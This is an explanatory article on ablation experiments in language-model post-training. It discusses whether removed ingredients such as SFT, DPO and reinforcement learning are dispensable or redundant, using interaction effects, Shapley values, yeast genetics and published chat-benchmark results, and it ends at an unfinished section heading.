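# Ablations of RLHF and post-training: are the removed ingredients dispensable or redundant?

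## What are the ingredients of post-training, and what does it mean to ablate one?

Post-training turns a language model into an assistant. It follows pretraining, in which developers train a neural network to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across trillions of tokens of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which can continue almost any document but does not reliably answer questions. The ingredients of post-training include example answers, human judgements about which of two answers is better, and reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward.

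An ablation is an experiment in which researchers remove one ingredient from a training recipe and measure what changes. Researchers have ablated most of the ingredients of post-training and often measured only a small loss. That could mean that the ingredient did nothing, that something else had the same effect, or that the test missed the damage. Knowing which is true would help explain why assistants behave as well as they do and what it would take for them to stop behaving well.

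### How a base model becomes an assistant

If a user asks GPT-3, a base model, to explain the Moon landing to a 6-year-old, it might respond with the theories of gravity, relativity and the Big Bang. Jan Leike, then head of alignment research at OpenAI, gave this example in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), explaining that the model predicts how the text would continue on a random webpage. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives a real continuation. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base produced George W. Bush's name and then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline for internet gambling rules and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model from the Allen Institute for AI, also named Bush but stopped after giving his dates in office.

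A prompt alone closes part of this gap. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains that developers can format the input as a dialogue between a user and an assistant, which the base model then continues with the assistant's reply. One early version put fourteen sample conversations before the user's request. If the Moon question came after them, the base model would probably give something like an answer.

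Many developers now add a phase called midtraining near the end of pretraining. The term has no standard definition. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2025) uses it for an intermediate phase that mixes general text with more specialised data, such as code, mathematics and text in the form of instructions. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 is a convenient example because all of its training data is public. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes up to 5.9 trillion tokens of pretraining followed by 100 billion of midtraining, which included instructions and worked reasoning to prepare the model for post-training. A "base model" of this sort has already trained on many requests paired with answers, and skipping the next stage does not undo that training.

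The next stage is supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Developers collect prompts and the responses they want, and train the model to predict those responses. The loss is the same as in pretraining, but it usually counts only the response tokens. For the Moon question, somebody writes a short, simple explanation, and training raises the probability of each of its tokens. InstructGPT, the assistant OpenAI built from GPT-3 in 2022, used roughly ten thousand such examples. Tülu 3 used about a million, most of them written by other models.

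SFT gives the model one answer to imitate. Preference data instead records a comparison between two. The model might produce one response in which astronauts fly to the Moon in a rocket, walk about and come home, and another that brings in orbital mechanics. A labeller, who may be a person or another AI model, marks the first as better. Developers then use many thousands of these pairs to train a reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a single score $r(x,y)$. The usual way to fit it is the Bradley–Terry formula,

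$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big),$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred response, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\sigma$ the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts the scores until the formula gives high probability to the choices that labellers actually made. A lead of one point corresponds to a 73% chance that the labeller prefers that response, a lead of two points to 88%. Only the difference counts: adding ten points to every response to the Moon question would change nothing.

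Reinforcement learning comes last. The model generates responses to the Moon question, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more likely. SFT, the reward model and reinforcement learning make up the classic recipe for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) set out this recipe for InstructGPT. Asked about the Moon landing, InstructGPT replied in one sentence that people went there, took pictures and sent them back so everyone could see them.

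### The objective, and two departures from it

The reinforcement learning step has a standard objective:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi(y\mid x)$ is the probability that it gives response $y$ to prompt $x$, and $D$ is the collection of training prompts. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over those prompts and the model's own responses to them, so the first term is the average score from the reward model. In the second term, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a reference model, normally a frozen copy of the model after SFT. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, measures how far the model in training has moved from the reference. It is the average of $\log \pi(y\mid x) - \log \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)$ over the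 responses of the model in training, and $\beta$ sets the penalty per unit of divergence.

Say the SFT model would give a particular account of the Moon landing once in a thousand tries, and training has raised that to once in ten. The difference in logarithms is about 4.6, so with $\beta$ at 0.1 the penalty subtracts 0.46 from that response's reward. The penalty grows without limit for responses that the SFT model would almost never produce. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes this as the barrier against degenerate text that happens to score well. Such text exists because the reward model only approximates what people want and can be badly wrong on responses unlike those in its training data. *Back to Basics* (2024) calls the penalty crucial, saying that a model trained without it loses coherence. A simple ablation would test this by setting $\beta$ to zero.

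Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which dates from 2023, reaches for the same objective without a separate reward model. The objective has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

in which $Z(x)$ merely makes the probabilities add up to one. Turned around, this gives the reward in terms of the two models: $r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x)$. The Bradley–Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the awkward $Z(x)$ cancels. Let $h(y)$ be the difference in logarithms that the KL penalty averages, taken for a single response $y$: it is positive if training has made that response likelier than it was under the reference model. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise directly on the preference pairs:

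$$-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\,h(y_w) - h(y_l)\,]\big)$$

DPO keeps the preference data, the reference model and $\beta$. Lambert says in *Lecture 1* of a course on the subject that DPO trains an implicit reward model. Its success is therefore not evidence that a model can do without reward information. DPO does give up fresh data, since in its basic form it learns from a fixed set of responses, while RLHF keeps generating new ones from the model as it changes.

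Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) keeps the reinforcement learning but computes $r(x,y)$ with a rule, such as one that checks whether the final answer to a mathematics problem is correct. A program could check that an account of the Moon landing stays under fifty words, but no rule can determine whether a 6-year-old would follow it. RLVR can also keep the KL penalty. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), a study of the Allen Institute's earlier OLMo 2, put a small model through SFT, DPO and two rounds of RLVR, with a reward of ten times the verifier's score and a KL coefficient of 0.01.

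### Removing, replacing and reducing

Papers use the word "ablation" for at least three different experiments. In the plainest, the experimenter leaves an ingredient out and puts nothing in its place. Ettinger and colleagues did this with the 7-billion-parameter reasoning version of Olmo 3, which they trained with and without DPO and with and without RLVR:

| Recipe | Average of ten benchmarks | GPQA (hard science questions) | IFEval (precise instructions) |
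|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 70.1 | 45.8 | 77.9 |
| SFT + DPO | 72.7 | 48.6 | 75.9 |
| SFT + RLVR | 71.9 | 42.7 | 82.8 |
| SFT + DPO + RLVR | 74.1 | 50.2 | 82.3 |

Removing DPO from the full recipe lowers the average by 2.2 points, from 74.1 to 71.9. Each figure comes from a single run, so a difference of a point or so may be noise. The RLVR problems also changed, because the team filtered them separately for each starting model. When the team tried both sets of problems on the SFT model, it performed similarly with either.

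In a replacement, experimenters remove an ingredient and put another in its place. The Olmo team also ran one of these. Their DPO pairs set responses from a strong model, Qwen3 32B, against responses from a much weaker one, Qwen3 0.6B. DPO on these pairs raised the average score from the starting checkpoint's 70.3 to 72.9. When the team instead dropped the weak responses and fine-tuned on the strong ones, the score fell to 64.5. The 8.4-point gap between the two outcomes overstates the benefit of comparing strong and weak responses, because DPO gained only 2.6 points over the starting checkpoint and the replacement lost the other 5.8. The team guesses that the strong responses were still worse than what the model had already trained on. A good replacement misleads in the opposite direction. If the new ingredient does the old one's job, the score holds up and the old one looks unnecessary,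 when the experimenters have only substituted for it.

An ablation can also reduce the amount of an ingredient. Lambert estimates that about a million prompts make a good foundation for the later stages, with quickly diminishing returns beyond that. If so, halving a very large SFT set could barely reduce performance even though the first ten thousand examples helped a great deal. The result would show how much the removed half contributed, but very little about SFT as a whole.

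All three have become harder to run cleanly. Some of the 2026 recipes Lambert describes train several specialist models, each with its own SFT and reinforcement learning, and then train a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra has more than ten specialists. Because each specialist has its own training, ablating the reward model in such a recipe takes many experiments.

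### Three readings of a small loss

Much early writing on AI alignment stressed how hard it is to state what people want, and how badly things can go when a powerful optimiser pursues an imperfect measure of it. RLHF optimises against such a measure, the reward model, yet its results were good. OpenAI found that labellers preferred the responses of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, and that InstructGPT made up facts less often and was slightly less toxic, though far from free of either fault. Two years later, Chaudhari, Aggarwal and colleagues (2024) wrote in *RLHF Deciphered* that an understanding of why the method succeeds still "remains largely elusive".

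OpenAI's partial explanation was that the training "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had, since it used less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining. That argument has weakened as post-training has grown. According to Lambert's figures, the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, used about 5% of the pretraining compute, and the share has risen since. But if most of what makes a good assistant is in place before post-training, small losses from ablations are less surprising, and they can be interpreted in three ways.

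The ingredient may be dispensable, meaning that it adds little to the full recipe and would add little to one with fewer ingredients. This was a common opinion of RLHF in the months after ChatGPT. Lambert recalls that many companies doubted they needed RLHF at all, and that "instruction tuning is enough for alignment" was a popular phrase. The opinion had some theoretical support from the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that post-training mainly selects a style and format for what the model already knows.

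The ingredient may instead be redundant, meaning that it has an effect, but something else in the recipe or in the pretraining data has the same effect, so removing either one alone changes little. Marks and colleagues do not make this claim about ablations, but their account suggests how it could be true. They hold that a base model has learned to simulate many characters, and that post-training supplies evidence about which of them the assistant is. Other text can supply that evidence too. In one experiment they cite, researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although it had trained on no examples of Pangolin doing so. The experiment shows that a description can have the same effect as a demonstration, though only for one trait, which is a small part of how an assistant behaves.

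The remaining possibility is that the ingredient is important but the tests are poor. Lambert takes this view of the small-data results, arguing that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on a narrow set of chat evaluations without carrying over to harder abilities. Lambert has worked on several of the best-known open post-training recipes, including Olmo 3, which is a reason to take the view seriously but also to want independent evidence. The Olmo 3 results support it a little. Removing DPO from the full recipe lowers the GPQA score by 7.5 points but raises the IFEval score by half a point, so a team that tested only on IFEval would have concluded that DPO was not needed.

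## How can an ingredient matter and yet show no effect when removed?

Suppose a model can learn to behave well either from pretraining text that shows how a good assistant responds or from post-training. Each source alone works 80% of the time, independently of the other. A model with both sources fails only when both fail, which happens 4% of the time (20% of 20%), so it behaves well 96% of the time. Removing one source lowers this to 80%, and removing both lowers it to zero.

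Suppose a model scores 96%, and removing either post-training or the assistant text in its pretraining data lowers the score by 16 points. Adding the two losses gives an expected score of 64% with both removed, but suppose the model actually scores zero. Either ingredient alone is then enough to reach 80%, yet each looks minor when removed because the other is still there.

### Removal effect, solo effect and interaction

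Four scores describe the case completely. Let $M_{11}$ be the score with ingredients A and B both present, $M_{10}$ the score with only A, $M_{01}$ the score with only B, and $M_{00}$ the score with neither. Then, for ingredient A,

$$\text{removal effect} = M_{11} - M_{01}$$

$$\text{solo effect} = M_{10} - M_{00}$$

$$\text{interaction} = M_{11} - M_{10} - M_{01} + M_{00}$$

*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (2023) gives the same interaction formula for trials in which patients receive both treatments, one of them, or neither. The interaction also equals the removal effect minus the solo effect, so A adds less when B is already present if the interaction is negative, and more if it is positive.

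The table compares the toy case with three others in which the full recipe also scores 96. The last four columns are for post-training.

| Case | Both | Post-training only | Pretraining text only | Neither | Removal effect | Solo effect | Interaction | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 96 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 16 | 80 | −64 | 48 |
| Separate | 96 | 48 | 48 | 0 | 48 | 48 | 0 | 48 |
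| Complementary | 96 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 96 | 0 | +96 | 48 |
| Dispensable | 96 | 1 | 95 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Dispensable post-training adds one point with or without the pretraining text. Removing redundant post-training lowers the success rate by 16 points, which a careful researcher would notice. But if each source succeeded 99% of the time instead of 80%, removing redundant post-training would lower the rate by only about one point, as removing dispensable post-training does. The two cases would still differ without the pretraining text, where post-training would add 99 points if it were redundant and one if it were dispensable.

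When ingredients are complementary, removing them one at a time overstates their combined effect rather than understating it. A reward model is useless until something trains on its scores, and reinforcement learning needs a reward to train on. Removing either one therefore loses all 96 points, and the two removal effects add up to 192.

The Shapley value tries to give each ingredient a single number. The economist Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide a group's winnings among its members. It takes every order in which the ingredients could join the recipe, notes what each one adds when its turn comes, and averages. Post-training in the toy case adds 80 points if it joins first and 16 if it joins second, an average of 48. For $n$ ingredients,

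$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[M(S\cup\{i\}) - M(S)\big]$$

where $N$ is the full set, $S$ is a group of ingredients already in place when ingredient $i$ joins, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly that group comes before it. Shapley values always add up to the whole gain, which removal effects do not. Yet post-training has the same value, 48, in three very different rows of the table. The Shapley value is a reasonable way to share out credit, but it cannot tell a developer what would happen if an ingredient were missing.

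The more backups a recipe has, the less important each one looks when it is removed. With a third source that also works 80% of the time, the full recipe scores 99.2. Removing one source then lowers the score by only 3.2 points, and removing two lowers it by 19.2, although any of the three could reach 80 alone.

The Olmo 3 results in the previous section include all four scores for DPO and RLVR, on top of SFT. On the ten-benchmark average, DPO has a removal effect of 2.2 points and a solo effect of 2.6, so the interaction is −0.4. As far as single runs can show, the gains from the two methods overlap little. But all four models had the same pretraining and SFT, so we cannot tell from these scores whether either of those stages overlaps with DPO. A later section gives the equivalent four scores for SFT and reinforcement learning.

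### Two causes, either of which is enough

Philosophers call this problem causal overdetermination. Two people each drop a lit match in a dry forest, and either match alone would have burned it down. A common test of whether something caused an event is whether the event would have happened without it. By this test, neither match caused the fire, because the other would have burned the forest anyway. Removing one ingredient at a time from a training recipe applies the same test, so it can make two ingredients both look unimportant when either alone would have been enough.

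In the toy case, chance determines whether good behaviour is overdetermined. Either source alone would have produced it in 64% of cases, only the pretraining text in 16%, only post-training in another 16%, and neither in the remaining 4%. The removal effect of post-training is therefore 16 percentage points, the share of cases in which only post-training would have worked. The interaction is −64, the overdetermined share with a minus sign. The Shapley value splits that share equally between the sources, so post-training's value is 16 plus half of 64, or 48.

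One way to fix the test is to ask whether the outcome would depend on a cause if the other cause were absent. For a training recipe, that means measuring an ingredient's solo effect. A developer who wants to save money on post-training and will keep the same pretraining data needs only the removal effect. Someone who wants to know why the model behaves well, or whether it still would after a change to the pretraining data, also needs the solo effect.

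### Double knockouts in yeast

Geneticists have the same problem when they delete genes, and they have far more data. Only about 20% of yeast's roughly 6,000 genes are individually necessary for survival under standard laboratory conditions (Usaj, Tan and colleagues, 2017, *TheCellMap.org*). This doesn't mean yeast could lose the other 80% all at once, because one gene can make up for the loss of another. To find out which genes do this, geneticists delete them two at a time. Sometimes two deletions that each do little harm are fatal together, which geneticists call synthetic lethality.

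Dean, Davis and colleagues (2008), in *Pervasive and Persistent Redundancy among Duplicated Genes in Yeast*, studied 201 pairs of genes that arose when an ancestral gene was copied. They deleted each gene alone and both together, then measured how fast each strain grew relative to normal yeast. They assumed that the effects of unrelated deletions multiply, so if yeast grows at 90% of the normal rate without gene A and at 80% without gene B, it should grow at 72% without both. They counted a pair as redundant if the strain missing both genes grew significantly slower than predicted.

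By this standard, 69 of the 201 pairs (34%) were redundant, including 49 in which only the double deletion was lethal. Dean and colleagues also tested 90 pairs of unrelated genes, and two fell significantly short of the expected growth, about as many as chance would produce. The 34% may be somewhat high, because the team left out 32 pairs in which deleting one gene was already lethal. The toy model would count as synthetically lethal, because each removal alone leaves 83% of the full recipe's score, so the expected score after both is 69%, but the actual score is zero.

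Redundancy is much rarer across the genome as a whole. Usaj and colleagues describe a collection of about 23 million double mutants, of which some 550,000, or roughly 2%, showed negative interactions (growth slower than expected). Two genes picked at random usually do not cover for each other, so a small ablation effect does not always imply hidden redundancy. The ingredients of post-training may be more like duplicated genes than random pairs, because SFT, preference data and reinforcement learning all push a model towards good answers to requests. This is only an analogy, and testing it requires removing two ingredients together.

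Whether a yeast gene looks dispensable also depends on the test. The 20% figure applies to standard laboratory conditions, and Dean and colleagues measured growth in a rich medium. They also describe genes that matter when yeast grows with MMS, a chemical that damages DNA. Such a gene could look dispensable in a test without MMS. Similarly, a model trained without an ingredient might do well on ordinary requests and badly on unusual ones.

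### Self-repair inside a trained network

Apparent redundancy also shows up when researchers disable part of a trained language model. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) gave a 7-billion-parameter model factual prompts, such as an unfinished sentence about the sport Honus Wagner played. They then disabled one attention layer (a part of the network that carries information between words) by replacing its output with the output it had produced for a different prompt, and measured how this changed the score the model gave to its top-ranked next token.

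Disabling a layer lowered the score by less than the layer's direct contribution. The researchers had expected it to fall by at least that much, and perhaps more if later layers relied on the disabled one. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and some late layers that normally suppress the favourite token suppressed it less. In the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss. McGrath and colleagues named the effect after the Hydra, the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. The network was trained without dropout, which disables parts at random and could teach a network to cope with missing parts, so dropout does not explain the effect.

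Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, disabled single attention heads, which are smaller than layers, and found self-repair on ordinary text in several model families. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct token and disabling it lowers the score by only 0.2, the other 0.3 is self-repair. The amount varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the score rose above its original level. Perhaps 30% of the repair came from a step that rescales the network's signals before the final output. Disabling a head makes the total signal smaller, so the rescaling amplifies what remains, and no backup component is needed to explain this part of the repair.

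Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) go further in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, arguing that what looks like repair reflects an opposing effect already present in the intact model. They weakened a signal by degrees instead of deleting it, in four models that had to judge statements true or false. A backup that switches on after a loss should do nothing until the signal is nearly gone, then activate abruptly. But most of the downstream components they studied changed in proportion to the signal, with 68 of 81 showing a reliable slope. Of these, 52 were "counterweights", whose contribution to the correct verdict rose steadily as the signal weakened. On this account, if a component adds ten units and its counterweight subtracts six, deleting the component lowers the total by only four, even though no other component has taken over its work.

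This is good evidence that apparent repair can be a reduction in suppression by other parts of the model. It is weaker evidence that all self-repair works this way, because the experiments used one task with a single answer token, and the team chose which parts to study by whether they promoted or suppressed words related to truth. Rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the effect in the cases they checked, far below Rushing and Nanda's 30%, which suggests that the mechanism depends on the task or on how researchers disable a component.

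Self-repair is only an analogy for what happens in a training recipe. These studies disable part of a network whose weights no longer change, so the network can't compensate by learning. Removing SFT before reinforcement learning produces a different network, which can learn during reinforcement learning some of what SFT would have taught it. The results are hard to interpret in both cases, though. McGrath and colleagues ask whether the responsible component is the one that had the effect in the intact network or the one that compensates once the first is removed. The same question remains open when removing an ingredient from a training recipe has little effect.

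### Which combinations to train

Finding redundancy requires more models than most ablations include. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, sets out the standard choices. With four ingredients, each present or absent, they compare as follows:

| Design | Models to train | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 5 | The removal effect of each ingredient |
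| Add-one-in | 5 | The gain at each step, in one chosen order |
| Full factorial | 16 | Every effect and every interaction |
| Half of the factorial | 8 | Average effects, with some interactions mixed together |

Leave-one-out compares the full recipe with four versions that each lack one ingredient. It never tests an ingredient without the others, so it cannot detect redundancy. Add-one-in starts from a baseline and adds ingredients one at a time. Most accounts of post-training have this form because the stages happen in sequence, so a table gives scores after SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning. The first ingredient added is credited with its solo effect, but the last is credited only with its removal effect. In the toy case, whichever source was added first would be credited with 80 points and the other with 16, so the order alone would decide which looked essential.

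A full factorial experiment trains a model with every combination of ingredients, so each added ingredient doubles the number of models. If one ingredient is part of the pretraining data, half of the models need a separate pretraining run. The model with none of the ingredients, $M_{00}$, is the least attractive to train because nobody would want to use it, but it is needed to calculate the solo effects and the interaction.

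A fractional factorial design saves money by training only a balanced subset of the possible combinations. Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026) used one in *Auto-Configuring Scientific Simulators with Lightweight Coding-Agent Adapters* to study four aids for an AI coding agent: a search tool, a memory sheet, an optional checker and a compulsory check before finishing. They ran eight of the 16 combinations, chosen so that interactions between pairs of aids would not distort the average effect of any one aid.

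Testing only eight of the 16 possible combinations makes redundancy harder to detect. The design cannot separate the interaction of one pair of aids from that of the other pair, so an overlap between search and memory would look the same as an overlap between the two checks. Each of the eight combinations also contained none, two or all four of the aids, so they did not directly measure the effect of adding one aid alone or removing one from the full set. An average effect cannot replace these measurements, because for two ingredients it equals the Shapley value, which is 48 whether the ingredients are redundant or complementary. Ho and colleagues did run one extra combination with three aids, and found that removing the search tool from the full set raised the score from 0.885 to 0.911.

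Half-fractions work better with more ingredients. With five ingredients, a half-fraction of 16 models can separate the interactions between every pair, provided that interactions among three or more ingredients are small. Each pair's interaction still combines four noisy scores, so it is less certain than a difference between two scores.

### When the scale decides the answer

The sign of an interaction can also depend on whether researchers compare scores by differences or by ratios. Suppose that a model passes 1% of the problems on a hard test with neither of two ingredients, 5% with only A, 10% with only B and 30% with both. In percentage points, A adds 4 alone and 20 alongside B, so the interaction is +16 and the ingredients seem to reinforce each other. In ratios, A multiplies the pass rate by five alone but only by three alongside B, so the interaction is negative and the ingredients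 seem to overlap.

The toy case also looks different when we compare failure rates as ratios. Removing post-training lowers the success rate by a seemingly modest 16 percentage points, from 96% to 80%, but it multiplies failures by five, from 4% to 20%. Adding post-training to a model with neither source cuts failures by the same factor, from 100% to 20%. By this measure, the removal effect is as large as the solo effect, and there is no interaction. For a developer concerned with the number of harmful answers, the fivefold increase may be the more relevant figure.

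*Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* (2022) points out that when two factors both influence an outcome, the effect of one must vary with the other when measured as a difference, as a ratio, or both. Some interactions remain under every rescaling that preserves the ranking of scores, but these are special cases. The clearest, described in *Choice of phenotype scale is critical in biobank-based G×E tests* (2026), is a factor that helps in one setting and harms in another. RLVR had this pattern in Olmo 3's scores on GPQA, a test of hard science questions. It lowered the score by 3.1 points without DPO and raised it by 1.6 with DPO. No rescaling that preserves the ranking could remove that interaction, though it might not appear in another training run.

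Geneticists can choose their scale by experiment. If two deletions leave yeast growing at 80% and 70% of the normal rate, the expected rate with both is 56% if the effects multiply, 50% if they add, and 70% if only the worse one counts. A strain that grew at 60% would show a positive interaction by the first two rules and a negative one by the third. *The Product neutrality function defining genetic interactions emerges from mechanistic models* (Fuentes Valenzuela, Francois and Skotheim, 2025) compared the rules on a collection of over 20 million yeast strains. For pairs in which the healthier single mutant grew at 72%, multiplication missed the actual rate by a median of 0.8%, addition by 9.8%, and counting only the worse deletion by 16.8%. Nobody has millions of post-trained models on which to compare the rules, so the best an ablation study can do is report all four scores and let readers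 check whether its conclusion holds on another scale.

A test's maximum score can also make ingredients look redundant when they aren't. If two ingredients each add 15 points of ability to a model that starts at 80, and the test stops at 100, the model scores 95 with either ingredient and 100 with both. Adding one ingredient alone raises the score by 15 points, but removing one from the full model lowers it by only 5, which looks like redundancy even though the ingredients' contributions don't overlap. On a harder test where the same model starts at 40, it would score 55 with either and 70 with both, so removing one would lower the score by the full 15 points.

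In the coding-agent study, the two checks would have looked dispensable if the agent had been tested only on easier tasks. On those tasks it scored 0.910 out of 1 without any aids and 0.917 with the checks, and Ho and colleagues say that it was already near a ceiling. On harder tasks, the checks raised the score from 0.720 to 0.781, nearly nine times the gain. Much of that difference came from preventing a few empty or broken files, each of which scores zero, so the harder tasks exposed a kind of failure as well as leaving more room to improve.

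## What happens when supervised fine-tuning is dropped?

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the first stage of the classic recipe, but reinforcement learning can start without it, because even a base model sometimes gives a good response. To find out whether SFT is dispensable or redundant, we need scores for all four combinations of the two stages. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, trained this full set for ordinary chat. They mainly wanted to know whether models chat better if they write out their reasoning before answering, but we can also use their results to answer the question about SFT.

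### Four versions of two models

Bhaskar and colleagues started from two base models, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. For SFT they used about 6,000 prompts, with responses from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. For reinforcement learning they used about 7,500 different prompts from real conversations with chatbots, and a reward model scored the responses.

Their main learning algorithm was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes eight responses to a prompt, and GRPO compares each response's score with the average of the eight. If seven responses score 1 and the eighth scores 9, the average is 2, so training makes the eighth response more likely and the others less likely. If all eight score the same, the model learns nothing from that prompt.

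The chat average in the table combines three benchmarks. WildBench compares each response with one from GPT-4, on a scale from −100 (much worse) to 100 (much better). AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard v2 run from 0 to 100. These are the results for the models that answer without writing out their reasoning:

| Base model | Neither | SFT only | RL only | Both | SFT solo effect | SFT removal effect | Interaction |
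|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | −19.8 | 12.0 | 23.5 | 31.0 | 31.8 | 7.5 | −24.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −28.4 | 7.1 | 9.8 | 32.1 | 35.5 | 22.3 | −13.2 |

SFT alone adds 31.8 points to the Qwen base model, but removing it from the full recipe loses only 7.5 points, so a team that ran only the removal might have concluded that SFT did little. Reinforcement learning makes up for about three quarters of what SFT would otherwise contribute to Qwen, but for little more than a third of what it contributes to Llama. On this measure, SFT is mostly redundant for Qwen and only partly redundant for Llama, and it is not dispensable for either.

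Shapley values show some of this difference. SFT gets 19.65 points of credit in Qwen and 28.9 in Llama. Reinforcement learning gets almost the same credit in both, 31.15 in Qwen and 31.6 in Llama, although removing it lowers Qwen's score by 19.0 points and Llama's by 25.0.

The pattern holds in the models that reason before answering, where the interaction is −33.9 for Qwen and −20.4 for Llama. It also held when the team repeated the Llama experiment with SFT responses from OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini instead of Gemini. Removing SFT then lowered performance by 23.4 points, and the interaction was again −13.2.

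### Why the two models differ

GRPO can only reinforce what the model already writes. If a base model gives a decent answer once in a hundred tries, a group of eight responses has about an 8% chance of containing at least one. If it gives one once in ten tries, the chance is 57%. Reward model scores are finer than pass or fail, so GRPO can still learn from the differences between bad responses, but a better starting point should make learning faster. Qwen starts 8.6 points above Llama on the chat average and gains 43.3 points from reinforcement learning alone, compared with 38.2 for Llama.

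Bhaskar and colleagues suspect that Alibaba tuned Qwen more heavily towards tasks like these before releasing it. If Qwen's pretraining data already included many instructions with answers, as a later section discusses, then the "neither" model had received something like SFT. Llama may also just have needed more time. Each GRPO run lasted only 120 steps, and nobody tested whether Llama would catch up without SFT in a longer run.

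The choice of algorithm matters at least as much as the choice of model. The team repeated the experiment with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an older method that trains a second network to predict rewards instead of using a group average. They also tried a version of DPO in which the starting model generates the responses and the reward model is used to label the better and worse ones.

| | GRPO | PPO | DPO |
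|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen: removal effect of SFT | 7.5 | 48.5 | 18.1 |
| Qwen: interaction | −24.3 | +16.7 | −13.7 |
| Llama: removal effect of SFT | 22.3 | 17.9 | 43.3 |
| Llama: interaction | −13.2 | −17.6 | +7.8 |

With PPO, Qwen without SFT ended at −22.0, slightly worse than the untrained model, while Qwen with SFT reached 26.5. SFT and reinforcement learning were complementary here, because PPO helped only when SFT came first. Likewise, DPO helped Llama only after SFT. The DPO result makes sense, since all the preference pairs come from the starting model and the best of several poor responses is usually still poor. PPO's failure on Qwen is harder to explain, because PPO worked on Llama from a lower starting score. It may be an accident of one run or of its settings.

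SFT is mostly redundant for Qwen when GRPO follows, but not when PPO does. A developer who dropped SFT because of the GRPO result and then switched to PPO would lose nearly everything.

### How far to trust the chat scores

In this experiment, the researchers began every prompt to the models without SFT with a fixed text describing a conversation in which a user asks a question and an assistant responds. The models with SFT did not need this prefix. It partly substitutes for SFT and improves the responses that reinforcement learning starts from. Without it, the models trained by reinforcement learning alone would probably have scored lower, and removing SFT would have looked more harmful.

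The scale of the benchmarks also affects the size of the interaction. On WildBench, moving a response from "much worse" than GPT-4's to "similar" counts for as much as moving it from "similar" to "much better", which is presumably harder. This scoring alone could make a second ingredient look less useful than the first. WildBench accounts for two thirds of the interaction in Qwen and nearly all of it in Llama. On Arena-Hard, SFT adds 4.3 points to Llama's score without reinforcement learning and 11.8 with it, so the interaction is positive. It becomes negative when the gains are measured as ratios, because SFT multiplies the score by 6.4 without reinforcement learning and by 3.6 with it.

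The evidence for Qwen is stronger. Its win rate on AlpacaEval is 4.5% with neither SFT nor reinforcement learning, 28.8% with SFT alone, 48.4% with reinforcement learning alone and 51.0% with both. SFT adds 24.3 points on its own but only 2.6 when reinforcement learning is also used. A ceiling effect is unlikely to explain the smaller gain, since a score near 50% leaves ample room for improvement.

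The paper gives a single score for each combination and, with only 40 training runs in total, probably repeated few of them. Repeating the runs could easily change the 7.5-point loss by a few points, but is unlikely to eliminate the gap between 7.5 and 31.8. Language models judged the responses on all three chat benchmarks, and they may share some of the reward model's preferences. On average, reinforcement learning after SFT added 166 words and nearly seven bullet points to each of Llama's responses. AlpacaEval corrects for length and Arena-Hard for style, but perhaps not completely. People ranked responses to 50 prompts, but none of those responses came from the models without SFT.

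Results differ on other benchmarks in the same experiment. On MMLU-Redux, which tests exam-style knowledge, SFT raises Qwen's score by 2.0 points when used alone and by 0.9 when added to GRPO, so it is close to dispensable. On creative writing, removing SFT from the full recipe lowers Llama's score by 36.7 points, and Qwen scores higher with SFT alone (61.9) than with reinforcement learning alone (50.7). Gemini's stories may contain techniques that the base models rarely produce themselves, in which case reinforcement learning would have little to reward.

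### DeepSeek-R1-Zero and the stage its successor put back

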